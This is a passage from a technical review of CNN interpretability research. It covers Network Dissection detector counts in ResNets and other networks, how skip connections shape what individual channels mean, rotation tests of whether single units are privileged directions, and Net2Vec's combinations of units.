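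The best individual units score somewhat higher in the ResNet than in the other networks, but the lead varies by object. On the project page of Bau and colleagues, the top train unit has an IoU of 0.293 in the ResNet, 0.145 in GoogLeNet and 0.126 in VGG-16. For dogs, the scores are nearly equal (0.216, 0.203 and 0.205), and for plants GoogLeNet is slightly ahead of the ResNet. Width helps here too, because the best of 2,048 units is likely to score higher than the best of 512 even when the typical unit is no better.

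### Widening AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width more directly by changing AlexNet. They tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, removed the fully connected layers after it, and averaged each activation map to one number, as a ResNet does. After training on Places365, the wider network was 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard one but had many more detectors and more unique detectors.

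In their longer account, Zhou and colleagues also tripled the middle convolutional layers, leaving only the first unchanged. The number of unique detectors then rose in the earlier layers as well. Accuracy again stayed within about half a point of the standard network's.

These experiments show that a network can gain detectors without classifying images noticeably better. They don't fully isolate the effect of width, because the wider networks also lacked fully connected layers. Testing a network with the original 256 units but no fully connected layers would show how much of the gain came from removing those layers.

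The gain also levelled off. With 1,024 or 2,048 units in the last layer, the number of unique detectors was not significantly higher than with 768. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it classify scenes. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the ResNet, which also learned to classify scenes and matched more concepts. Even with 2,048 units, AlexNet's last layer is not equivalent to a ResNet's.

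The limit also depends on counting single units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) scored 512 learned directions in ResNet-18, where no layer has more than 512 units. Of these directions, 407 exceeded an IoU of 0.04, and together they matched 269 concepts, including 165 scenes and 66 objects. A method that searches for good directions has an advantage over one that takes the units as they are, but the result suggests that a layer with few unit detectors can still represent many concepts.

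### What the list of concepts leaves out

The number of unique detectors also depends on how many concepts Broden has in each category. It has only 47 textures and 11 colours, so a layer that detected only textures and colours could have at most 58 unique detectors. The 36 colour units in AlexNet's first layer, for example, can match at most 11 different colours.

Part of the rise in unique detectors with depth may thus come from the list of categories, which has more names for objects than for colours. The list also has no category for edges, which many early units detect. This problem affects the rater study less because people could describe the units in their own words, and that study still found a strong shift from colours to objects.

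The list may miss most of the concepts that matter in specialised networks. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) retrained four ImageNet networks, including ResNet-152, to find cancer in breast X-rays. Two radiologists and a medical physicist then described units from the networks' late layers. They named one layer4 unit in the ResNet "architectural distortion" (a disturbance in the normal arrangement of breast tissue) and another "fatty breast texture".

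A general-purpose list of objects and textures has no good label for either. The experts also found units with no clear connection to cancer and others that mixed several phenomena. Wu and colleagues deliberately included units that responded mostly to cancer, so we can't use the 134 descriptions they collected to determine what share of the units was interpretable.

### How the training task changes the counts

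Networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains several objects and recognising them helps to identify the scene. In slides from Zhou and colleagues, the ImageNet ResNet has more object detectors than the Places ResNet, but they cover fewer objects. Units that prefer different ImageNet dog breeds would probably all receive the label "dog". Broden may also favour Places networks, since many of its object labels come from ADE, a collection of scene images.

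More unique detectors don't always make a network more useful for a new task. Bau and colleagues used the last-layer activations of different networks to recognise 40 human actions in photographs. Networks with more unique object detectors generally did better, but the ImageNet ResNet-152 did best, even though the Places version had more of these detectors.

Object detectors can appear without training on class labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on captioning COCO photographs, each with five human captions. A second network used the ResNet's features to generate the captions. Many object detectors emerged in the ResNet's last convolutional layer, though the paper shows this result only as a chart.

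Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, mostly developed texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. One of them learned to colour grey photographs and developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Training on captions seems better than these tasks at producing object detectors, but nearly all the self-supervised networks were based on AlexNet, so some of the difference may come from the architecture.

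Chen and colleagues kept the architecture of ResNet-50 the same but trained it adversarially, on images with small alterations chosen to make the network fail. Compared with standard training, this shifted about 10% of the units to detecting colours and textures, mostly at the expense of objects and parts. Across the three architectures they tested, the increases in colour and texture detectors were often larger in higher layers, where object detectors are normally most common.

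The retrained ResNet nevertheless relied less on texture. When shape and texture conflicted, as in an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, it classified 70% of images by shape, counting only those it classified by one of the two cues. The figure for the standard network was 22%. A network can therefore have more texture units yet depend less on texture, so it is risky to infer behaviour from detector counts.

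Chen and colleagues found the same combination in a ResNet-50 trained only on images with altered textures. It classified images by shape in 81% of cases and also had more colour and texture units than the standard network. After further training on ordinary ImageNet images, it classified by texture in about 80% of cases and had more object and part units than before. The balance between simple and complex detectors therefore depends partly on the training images, even in networks with identical layers.

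### Batch normalisation

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places205 with and without batch normalisation. The version with batch normalisation had far fewer detectors, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% versus 50.0%). Three other AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

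This is hard to reconcile with the ranking of architectures, because ResNets use batch normalisation after every convolution and still have the most unique detectors. Their other features, such as depth, width or skip connections, may add more detectors than batch normalisation removes. Or the effect may be specific to AlexNet. Training the same ResNet with and without batch normalisation would help decide between these explanations, provided both versions reached similar accuracy.

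Bau and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that batch normalisation removes differences in scale between units, which makes it easier for training to rotate the representation and spread a concept over several units. One reason to doubt this is that batch normalisation and the ReLU that usually follows it both act on each unit separately, so the network still treats single units differently from other directions.

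Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a similar case. When Bau and colleagues removed it from AlexNet's fully connected layers, the network developed more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their ResNets without dropout, yet Zhou and colleagues found many object detectors in the ResNets they dissected. So neither AlexNet result reliably predicts what the same change would do in a ResNet.

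## What skip connections do to a unit's meaning

A residual block adds its result to its input channel by channel, so channel 25 after the block is partly channel 25 from before it. Plain networks have no such link between units with the same number in different layers. A concept detector in one block of a ResNet may therefore be the same detector that appeared in the previous block.

### Why channel numbers matter within a stage

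The numbering of units in a plain network is arbitrary. Swapping units 25 and 80 in one layer, along with their corresponding weights in the next, leaves the network's output unchanged. The same swap in a single residual block would add the new channel 80 to the old channel 25. Preserving the output would require the same swap in every block of the stage. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) describes the general constraint that layers joined by skip connections must share the same ordering.

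The link between same-numbered channels breaks at the start of a new stage, because each output channel of the projection shortcut is a weighted sum of all the input channels. When ResNet-18 enters layer3, for example, the new channel 25 on the skip path mixes 128 old channels. He and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the old channels and fills the additional ones with zeros. In that version, channel 25 would stay linked to channel 25 through all four stages.

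Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) followed individual channels through ResNet-50 in their student project, *Visualizing Residual Networks*. For each channel, they looked at the nine ImageNet validation images that activated it most.

| Channel | First block of the stage | Later blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 79 (res2) | a pattern | little change |
| 210 (res2) | nothing recognisable | parallel lines |
| 7 (res5) | men in suits in seven of nine images | men in suits in all nine |
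| 1620 (res5) | horned animals | no more horned animals |
| 1660 (res5) | one tandem bicycle | six, then nine tandem bicycles |

Channel 1660 was chosen because it was interesting, and the other four were chosen at random. Channels 7 and 1660 became more selective for something they already responded to, but 210 and 1620 changed what they responded to. Channels with the same number are therefore connected across blocks but may need different labels.

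In AlexNet, the researchers had to search for matching units in the last two convolutional layers, and few pairs shared more than one of their nine top images. Across a stage boundary in ResNet-50, a preliminary look suggested that one feature usually had several counterparts in the next stage, and that these counterparts then diverged.

### Skip, overwrite or mix

Longon measured how the two parts of the sum affect a channel in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. For each channel, I is the value that arrives on the skip path, B is the block's own contribution just before the sum, and O is the output after the sum and ReLU. An optimisation program generated one synthetic image that strongly activates the centre position of I and another that does the same for B. The mix ratio compares the output's responses to these two images:

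M = O(image preferred by the input) / O(image preferred by the block)

With invented activations, the three outcomes look like this:

- **Skip:** The output is 6 for the input's image and 2 for the block's image, so M = 3. The channel mostly keeps its old preference.
- **Overwrite:** The values are 1 and 5, so M = 0.2. The block's preference dominates.
- **Mix:** The values are 4 and 5, so M = 0.8. Either feature activates the channel.

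These are regions of a continuous range. Longon capped M at 5 and also assigned 5 to channels where a negative block response made the ratio unusable.

In block 1.1, the second block of layer1, channel 25 is an example of a skip, channel 19 of a mix and channel 38 of an overwrite. Longon did not study the first block, 1.0, because the max-pooling layer before it made it hard to generate suitable synthetic images.

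Overwriting dominates in the blocks that start a new stage (2.0, 3.0 and 4.0). The ratios are more varied in 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, where the input skips past the block unchanged. Block 4.1 also has an unchanged skip path, but all 512 of its channels have ratios below 0.25. Longon leaves the reason open.

The input's feature can remain in the stream even when the ratio is low. If the output is 2 for the input's image and 20 for the block's image, M is only 0.1, but later blocks can still use the 2. Network Dissection may still give the channel a new label, because it considers only the strongest 0.5% of activations. This is an inference from how the two measures work, since Longon didn't compute Network Dissection labels.

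The network seems to produce skips by making the block's contribution small. In blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, channels with higher mix ratios had significantly smaller weights in both the block's last convolution and the batch normalisation after it. The normalisation weights are stronger evidence, because normalisation largely cancels the effect of the convolution weights' overall size.

It is less clear how overwriting works. The block may inhibit a channel by subtracting from it when the input's preferred feature appears. Many overwrite channels did have a negative B for the input's image, and in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 their B values were significantly lower than those of skip channels. But many skip channels also had negative values.

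Longon then looked at the ImageNet validation images for which a channel's input was positive. If inhibition explains overwriting, B should fall as I rises, especially in overwrite channels. This held in block 3.1 but not in 1.1 or 2.1. Inhibition may explain overwriting in some channels, while in others the block's contribution may be much larger than the input.

### One feature at two sizes

In some mixed channels, the input responds to a small version of a feature and the block's output responds to a larger version of the same feature. The summed channel responds to both, which makes it more scale-invariant, or less sensitive to the feature's size. This split is plausible because the block's extra convolutions usually give its output a larger receptive field than the input has.

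Longon required a channel to pass three tests:

1. M lies between 2/3 and 3/2, so the output responds about equally to both preferred images.
2. Enlarging the input's preferred image makes the block respond more strongly to it. The enlargement crops the central 112×112 pixels and stretches them to 224×224.
3. Shrinking the block's preferred image makes the input respond more strongly to it. The smaller image is padded with reflections to restore its original size.

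Channels passed in blocks 1.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 3.1, but none did in 3.0, 4.0 or 4.1. For example, channel 15 of block 2.0 passed for small and large black dots, and channels 113 and 178 of block 3.1 passed for curved cylinders. Channel 25 of block 3.1 also passed, but it has no special relation to skip channel 25 in block 1.1, because two stage boundaries lie between them.

Dropping the first test added only a few channels in 4.0 and 4.1, so overwriting isn't the main reason layer4 lacks scale-invariant channels. Receptive fields there are close to as large as the image, which leaves little room for a larger version of the same feature. This can't explain the result in 3.0, where a fair number of channels passed once Longon dropped the first test.

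As a check, Longon repeated the tests with each channel's top nine ImageNet images in place of the synthetic ones. Only 23 channels passed both versions: one in 1.1, four in 2.0, nine in 2.1 and nine in 3.1. Longon still expects false positives, because passing the tests doesn't show that the block and its input detect the same feature with correspondingly scaled filters.

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, kept only the first two tests. Six of 64 channels passed in block 1.1, two of 128 in 2.0, 23 of 128 in 2.1 and 46 of 256 in 3.1. Using fewer tests should not reduce the number of channels that pass, but the count in 2.0 fell from four to two, probably because of random variation in the synthetic images, which Longon says can change the results.

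### Does the network use these channels?

In the 2025 study, Longon also tested whether these channels help the network recognise enlarged objects, using ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation to see how the output changes. Longon replaced the values of all 23 passing channels in block 2.1 with each channel's average activation at the centre position, so that they no longer carried information about the image, and separately did the same for the 46 in block 3.1. For comparison, Longon ablated the same number of randomly chosen channels that had failed the tests, with ten random selections per block.

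The network then classified the ImageNet validation images at five levels of enlargement, from 10% to 50%. At 10%, the program cropped each 256-pixel image to its central 231 pixels and resized the crop to 224 pixels.

The scale-invariant channels might be more useful in general. To reduce this problem, Longon chose sets of random channels in block 2.1 whose ablation reduced accuracy on unenlarged images more than ablating the scale-invariant channels did. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so accuracy there could be up to 1% higher with the random channels ablated than with the scale-invariant ones.

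The result is the ratio of accuracy after ablating the scale-invariant channels to accuracy after ablating random ones. Suppose both accuracies are 60% at normal size, so the ratio is 1. If they fall to 49% and 50% on enlarged images, the ratio drops to 0.98, which means the scale-invariant channels mattered slightly more for enlarged images. In the actual experiment, the ratio was lower at every level of enlargement than at normal size, in both blocks. Longon describes the effect as small but consistent.

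This suggests that the channels help with enlarged objects, but it isn't conclusive. The test never shrank the images, and cropping removes the surroundings as well as enlarging the object. Both studies also used the same trained ResNet-18, so they don't show how common such channels are in other ResNets.

### Refinement or many short paths?

Two broader accounts of residual networks lead to different expectations about unit labels. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argue that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature, the later blocks refine those estimates, and new features appear only at the next stage. If so, a unit's label should stay the same within a stage while the unit's fit with the concept improves, as happened with the tandem bicycles.

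One hypothesis is that a channel's value after each block equals, on average, the value it is approaching. This can be written as E[a_k − A] = 0, where a_k is the channel's value after block k, A is the value it is approaching, and E is the average over images. In a test of ResNet-50 on 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in the first three stages and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block, but the last stage underestimated the final values.

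An average error of zero is weak evidence that a label is stable. A channel could start with a value of 4 for dogs and 0 for cars, and end with 0 for dogs and 4 for cars. With equal numbers of dog and car images, the average change would be zero, even though the dog detector had become a car detector. The shrinking spread is also partly expected if A is the output of the stage's last block, because fewer blocks remain to change the value.

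*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) defines refinement by its effect on the loss, the error measure that training reduces. When a block adds a small contribution F to the stream h, the loss changes by about F · ∂L/∂h. Training therefore favours contributions that point against the gradient ∂L/∂h. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the cosine between F and ∂L/∂h was negative for all blocks, and more negative in later ones.

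But this doesn't require stable labels either. In the last block of a 110-layer ResNet, the cosine between the block's contribution and the gradient was around −0.1. Only about 1% of the contribution's squared length therefore lies along the gradient, and the rest could change individual channels in other ways.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also conclude that the convolutions on the skip path are mainly responsible for forming new representations, while most blocks refine them. If so, labels should change little after the stream passes through such a convolution. This is hard to reconcile with Longon's finding that the block usually contributes more than the projected input at the start of a stage. The number of blocks may explain the difference, since the 110-layer network has 18 per stage and ResNet-18 has only two.

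*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) gives the second account, which treats a ResNet as a collection of paths. At each block, a path either goes through the convolutions or skips them, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, and so 256 paths. In a network with 54 blocks, almost all of the gradient during training came from paths that went through the convolutions in only 5 to 17 blocks.

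The paths through a residual network depend little on each other. Removing any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but removing one block from a 54-block ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. Blocks at the start of a stage mattered somewhat more. Removing ten blocks raised the error from about 6% to about 20%.

On this account, a unit's label describes the sum of contributions from many blocks, and no single block has to detect the concept alone. Removing a block should usually weaken a detector rather than destroy it. Different blocks may also respond to different things, whereas the refinement view suggests that they improve the same feature. These are inferences, because Veit and colleagues measured classification error, not what individual units respond to.

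In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* (2024), Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte found that the blocks of a stage in a CIFAR-10 ResNet smoothly approach the stage's final estimate. However, ordinary ResNets didn't learn to settle there. In a small example network, applying the last block repeatedly moved the estimate past its target. It is therefore reasonable to call the network's steps "refinement", as long as the word doesn't imply that they would converge if they continued.

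A pattern over several channels may also stay the same across blocks. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, *Residual Alignment* (2024) examined the directions in which small changes to the stream most affect each block's contribution. These directions lined up between blocks after training, but not before. A feature could therefore persist as a direction even as the labels of single units change.

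For ResNet-18, the refinement account fits the skip channels best and the overwrite channels worst. Block 4.1 is the clearest problem for the account, and in Greff and colleagues' test of ResNet-50, the last stage was also the one that deviated. But an overwrite may still leave a channel's label unchanged if the block detects a sharper version of the same feature. Scoring the same channels on labelled images before and after each block would show whether this happens.

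### Counting detectors in a residual stream

Because channels persist within a stage, detectors in successive blocks are not independent. Suppose one block has 100 dog detectors and the next has 110, and 90 of the channels are in both groups. Adding the counts gives 210 detectors, but they occupy only 120 channels. The problem is worse in the third stage of ResNet-152, where reading the 1,024 channels after each of the 36 blocks gives 36,864 units to score.

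The ResNet-50 totals from Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because they include only one block per stage.

A channel can appear to detect different things depending on where in a block it is measured. In the last block of ResNet-50, for example, channel 1660 responded to bicycle spokes before the sum and to tandem bicycles after it. Chu and colleagues suggest that the block adds evidence from part of the bicycle to improve the existing detector. Network Dissection might label the same channel "wheel" before the sum and "bicycle" after it, although nobody in that project computed such scores.

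Scoring only the block's contribution can also mislead, because it can miss what the block removes. If a block subtracts strongly from a channel whenever a dog appears, Network Dissection misses those negative values because it uses only the highest activations. The unit would get no dog label before the sum, even though the block had removed a dog detector from the stream. Comparing the channel's scores before and after the block would reveal the change.

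Bau and colleagues labeled units in the last blocks of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 after the sum. If those blocks overwrite their input as heavily as block 4.1 does in ResNet-18, most of the labels reflect the final block's own contribution. Longon measured only ResNet-18, however, and the same pattern may not hold in the deeper networks, which have three blocks in that stage instead of two.

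## Whether single units are special directions

Network Dissection can score any direction in a layer's activation space, including those of single units. If random directions match concepts as often as units do, finding a unit that detects dogs is not evidence that training aligns concepts with units.

Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful as single units by comparing sets of top images. For each unit, they collected the images that activated it most. For each random direction, they took a randomly weighted sum of the layer's activations and collected the images with the highest sums. They tested AlexNet and a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both kinds of image set seemed to have a common theme, but the researchers computed no score that could have revealed a difference between units and random directions.

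Bau and colleagues framed the disagreement as two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer match some concept, so units do too. The second is that such matches are rare, and units have them because training aligns concepts with units. Replacing the units with random directions should leave the number of detectors about the same if the first hypothesis is true and reduce it if the second is.

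### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. At each position in an image, the layer's 256 units produce a vector of 256 values, f(x). Multiplying this vector by a 256×256 matrix Q gives Qf(x), in which each value is a weighted sum of all the units' values. They chose a random rotation matrix for Q, which preserves the lengths of vectors and the distances between them. Then they ran Network Dissection on the 256 new values as if they were units.

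In a layer with two units, rotating by 45° replaces the activations a and b with 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(b − a). If a dog produces (2, 0) and a car (0, 2), the rotated values are (1.4, −1.4) and (1.4, 1.4). The first value no longer distinguishes dogs from cars, but the second is still high only for cars.

With 256 units, a rotated direction is much less likely to match a concept. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, and even the largest is usually about 0.2. A unit that detected dogs perfectly would therefore contribute little to any one rotated direction.

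The rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, which contradicts the first hypothesis. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, written Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the units unchanged and α = 1 is the full rotation. In the two-unit example, α = 0.5 would rotate by 22.5°. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors. The Places network lost more, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to it having more detectors to begin with.

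Their examples also suggest why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some rotated directions, such as one that matched heads, the strongest images looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's.

The 80% drop shows only that units match concepts better than random directions do. A search for the best direction for each concept might well find better matches than the units, as the 407 learned detectors in ResNet-18 suggest.

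The drop also doesn't mean that most units are interpretable. In the slides from Zhou and colleagues, the Places AlexNet had detectors for 40 different objects. An 80% drop would leave detectors for only eight, whether or not the 175 units that detected no object had any clear meaning.

The figure refers to unique detectors. The total number of detectors may have fallen less, because many rotated directions could match the same few concepts.

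### Why the rotated network can be just as accurate

Rotating f(x) by Q loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation. If g is the rest of the network, the original output is g(f(x)). A network that receives Qf(x) and first multiplies it by Qᵀ computes g(QᵀQf(x)), which equals g(f(x)). If the next layer starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WQᵀ gives the same result without an extra step.

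Zhou and colleagues checked whether training can find such a solution. They froze a Places365 AlexNet up to the pooling layer after its last convolution, reset the three fully connected layers above, and retrained those layers with and without a random rotation of their input. The original network's accuracy was 50.3%. After retraining, it was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

The later layers evidently don't need concepts to be aligned with units. If units still match concepts much more often than random directions do, something else in the network or its training must be the cause.

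### The ReLU explanation

The usual explanation is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately. In the retraining check, the rotation came after the ReLU, so the next layer could undo it. A rotation before the ReLU can destroy information.

A ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) and (2, −2) into (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are still different. But rotating the original activations by 45° first gives (0, −1.4) and (0, −2.8), and the ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both.

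*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) works out which invertible linear changes before a ReLU have an exact equivalent after it. Only reordering the units and multiplying each one by a positive number do. Both keep the units separate, so the unit axes are special directions for a ReLU layer. Without an activation function, every invertible linear change would have an equivalent, and no set of axes would be special.

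*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes like these a privileged basis, because features have an incentive to align with them. To see where this incentive might come from, suppose a network computes a value that is positive for dogs and negative for everything else. The ReLU can remove the negative part without affecting other concepts if the value has its own unit, but not if the value is spread across units that also represent other concepts. The paper warns, however, that features often don't align with a privileged basis. One reason is that a network may store more features than it has units.

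Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested rotations before the ReLU in a small CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy and no skip connections. They rotated the first layer's values, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then did the same for each following layer in turn. Retraining couldn't undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had been left with random weights. In a similar experiment, Godfrey and colleagues found that reordering and rescaling the units reduced accuracy much less than rotating them.

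These experiments show that the unit axes matter to the network's computation, but not that the ReLU causes concepts to align with them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides more direct evidence by changing the activation function to privilege a different set of axes. After training, activations clustered around the new axes rather than the unit axes. However, clustering around an axis does not show that the axis matches a nameable concept.

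*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that privileged axes emerge because of the constraints a task places on the network. This is compatible with the ReLU explanation, since the activation function could determine which axes are available and the task could determine what they represent.

### The rotation test on ResNet-50

In a standard ResNet, a ReLU follows each addition of a block's output to its skip connection. This should give units read after the ReLU an advantage over random directions. Skip connections link same-numbered channels within a stage, so the ReLU acts on the same axes after every block. The prediction is less clear for a block's output before the addition, because no ReLU has acted on it yet.

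Godfrey and colleagues ran the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. They measured the share of units that qualify as detectors, whereas Bau and colleagues had counted unique detectors.

| Network | ReLU after the sum? | Share of interpretable units under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | no | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network | no | rises |

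The result for the ordinary ResNet-50 agrees with the AlexNet result. It also shows that the drop isn't limited to the number of different concepts. But the paper gives the shares only in charts, so they can't be compared exactly with the 80% for AlexNet. The size of the drop could also vary with the layer, the training data and the number of units.

The modified ResNet-50 supports the ReLU explanation. It presumably kept its batch normalisation, which also treats every channel separately, so batch normalisation alone doesn't seem enough to give units an advantage. The network still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, which is further evidence that a network can classify well without aligning concepts with units.

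The comparison has two weaknesses. The two networks without a ReLU after the sum had far fewer units that matched concepts to begin with, so there was less room for a drop. Godfrey and colleagues also trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves but downloaded the ordinary one already trained, so differences in training may have contributed to the result.

The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain, because rotation should make no difference if units and random directions are equally good. A few channels may vary far more than the rest. Suppose one of 2,048 channels varies 200 times as much as any other. Its typical weight in a random direction is about 1/45, still enough to outweigh all the other channels together. About half of the rotated directions would then be high wherever this channel is high, and many could get its label. The share of interpretable units would rise without the network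 representing any more concepts.

Godfrey and colleagues found a similar rise in convolutional layers inside the residual blocks. They report it for the modified ResNet-50 in the main text and describe the same tendency for both versions in the appendix. If the rise holds for the ordinary ResNet-50, that network's units have an advantage over random directions after the sum but not everywhere inside the block.

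### Do different networks learn the same axes?

If training favours particular axes, separately trained networks might end up with similar units. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found consistent axes across networks with different architectures and training objectives. The axes were also consistent between different people's brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision.

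The test uses one set of images or sounds to pair each unit in one system with the most similar unit in another, then measures the correlation between the two on a different set. It then rotates one system's axes and repeats the matching. If the units were arbitrary directions, the rotation would not change the correlation on average.

The advantage over random axes can be small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used the same method on language models and found an average correlation of 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The original units scored higher in all 12 pairs of models, but the best rotation the researchers could find did better than the original units. Shared axes also don't show that the units on them are concept detectors because, as the researchers point out, an axis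 can recur across networks without matching anything people can name.

The agreement is also far from complete in vision networks. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another, using a connection that could only reorder and rescale units. Accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. When the connection could combine units arbitrarily, the joined network was nearly as accurate as the originals.

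Brown and colleagues found weaker agreement between ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They paired the units of two networks in the best possible way and measured how closely the paired units' activations matched. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. Two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, except among the narrowest networks.

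This doesn't necessarily contradict Khosla and colleagues, who compared units with randomly rotated axes, because units can agree more than random directions do and still be far from identical. But it suggests that there are many good sets of axes, and that the random starting weights affect which one a network learns.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether some axes are more useful than others. They trained 180 networks, based on AlexNet and another small architecture, on CIFAR-10 and rewarded each for either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network in one layer. The matching networks were more accurate for every layer tested, and the gap grew with depth. However, the similarity measure also depended on the layer's activations as a whole, so training a network to avoid the reference's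 axes may also have removed useful information. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the axes.

Skip connections may help pass on the axes that a network happens to start with. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained ConvNeXt into a new network, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights, the units of the two networks matched much better in the layers above. If ordinary ResNets behave the same way, which units detect dogs in a late block may depend partly on what the first few blocks happened to learn.

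## Concepts carried by several units together

The rotation tests involve choosing a direction and looking for a concept that matches it. A separate question is how many units it takes to find a given concept.

### Two units that find a concept together

Suppose a layer has 2,000,000 positions across all the probe images, and two of its units are each active on 10,000 of them (0.5%). Both are active together on only 300 positions, which are exactly the positions where a certain concept appears. Each unit's IoU with the concept is 300 / 10,000 = 0.03, so neither counts as a detector. But a rule that requires both units to be active has an IoU of 1 with the concept.

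A weighted sum can express this rule. Each unit has the value 1 where it is active and 0 elsewhere, and the rule marks the positions where the sum of the two values exceeds 1.5.

The fixed threshold explains part of the difference, though. Even a unit that detected only this concept would score at most 0.03, because it too would be active on 10,000 positions. The pair scores higher both because it combines two units and because its rule can mark as few positions as necessary. Published comparisons between units and directions often fail to separate these two advantages.

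### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much it helps to combine units. They used the 682 Broden concepts that have labelled pixels and followed the same steps for each one:

1. Threshold every unit's activation map at its top 0.5%, as in Network Dissection, to get a map of ones and zeros.
2. Multiply each map by a weight, add up the results for all units in the layer, and mark the pixels where the sum is positive.
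3. Adjust the weights on training images so that the marked pixels match the labelled ones as closely as possible. Concept pixels count for more if the concept is small, since the background would otherwise dominate.
4. Compute the IoU on separate validation images and compare it with that of the best single unit, which is also chosen on the training images.

A second task was to decide whether an image contains the concept at all. For this, Fong and Vedaldi averaged each unit's map into one number and learned a weight for each unit and a single constant. To test smaller groups, they kept only the units with the largest weights in absolute value and trained new weights for those units alone.

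Most of their results come from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They also tested VGG-16, GoogLeNet and five AlexNets trained without human labels, but no ResNet. The table shows, for the ImageNet AlexNet, the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
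| Recognising it in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A combination should never do worse than the best single unit, because the training could put all the weight on that unit. The decline in the first row therefore doesn't necessarily mean that single units become good enough in deeper layers. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures to concepts with very few training images and to objects that cover less than 1% of the image, which are hard to outline on the coarse maps of later layers. In the second task, 103 of the 133 failures at conv5 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images.

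On average, the combinations did better in every layer. The improvement in the last convolutional layer was roughly two- to fourfold for networks trained on class labels and five- to sixfold for those trained without human labels. This suggests that networks trained without human labels spread concepts over more units.

The number of units needed depends on the type of concept. At conv5, which has 256 units, pixel marking worked best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognition levelled off at around 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other types. For materials and parts, pixel marking got worse with more than 8 units. Fong and Vedaldi think this was because training became less stable with more weights to learn, so more than 8 units may carry information about a material.

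These results place the code in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, between local and fully distributed. Units that match a concept fairly well on their own tend to get larger weights in the combination. This correlation was significant for 82% of concepts at conv5, compared with 47% at conv1.

Single units also miss many examples completely. The best dog unit had an IoU of 0 on many photographs of dogs, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. The learned combination still produced useful outlines for most of the dog images Fong and Vedaldi sampled, including some where its results were weaker.

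The method has two limitations that affect these numbers in opposite directions. The first is that the formula for marking pixels has no constant, so it can't solve the example with two units. To keep either unit from marking pixels on its own, both weights would have to be zero or negative, and then their sum could never be positive. Other units would have to supply the missing information. Net2Vec may therefore underestimate what combinations of units can do.

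However, the IoU is measured only on images that contain the concept. If a set of weights for dogs also marks cats, its IoU drops only on images that contain both. The weights for dogs and cats were very similar, with a cosine of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction.

### Probes and concept vectors

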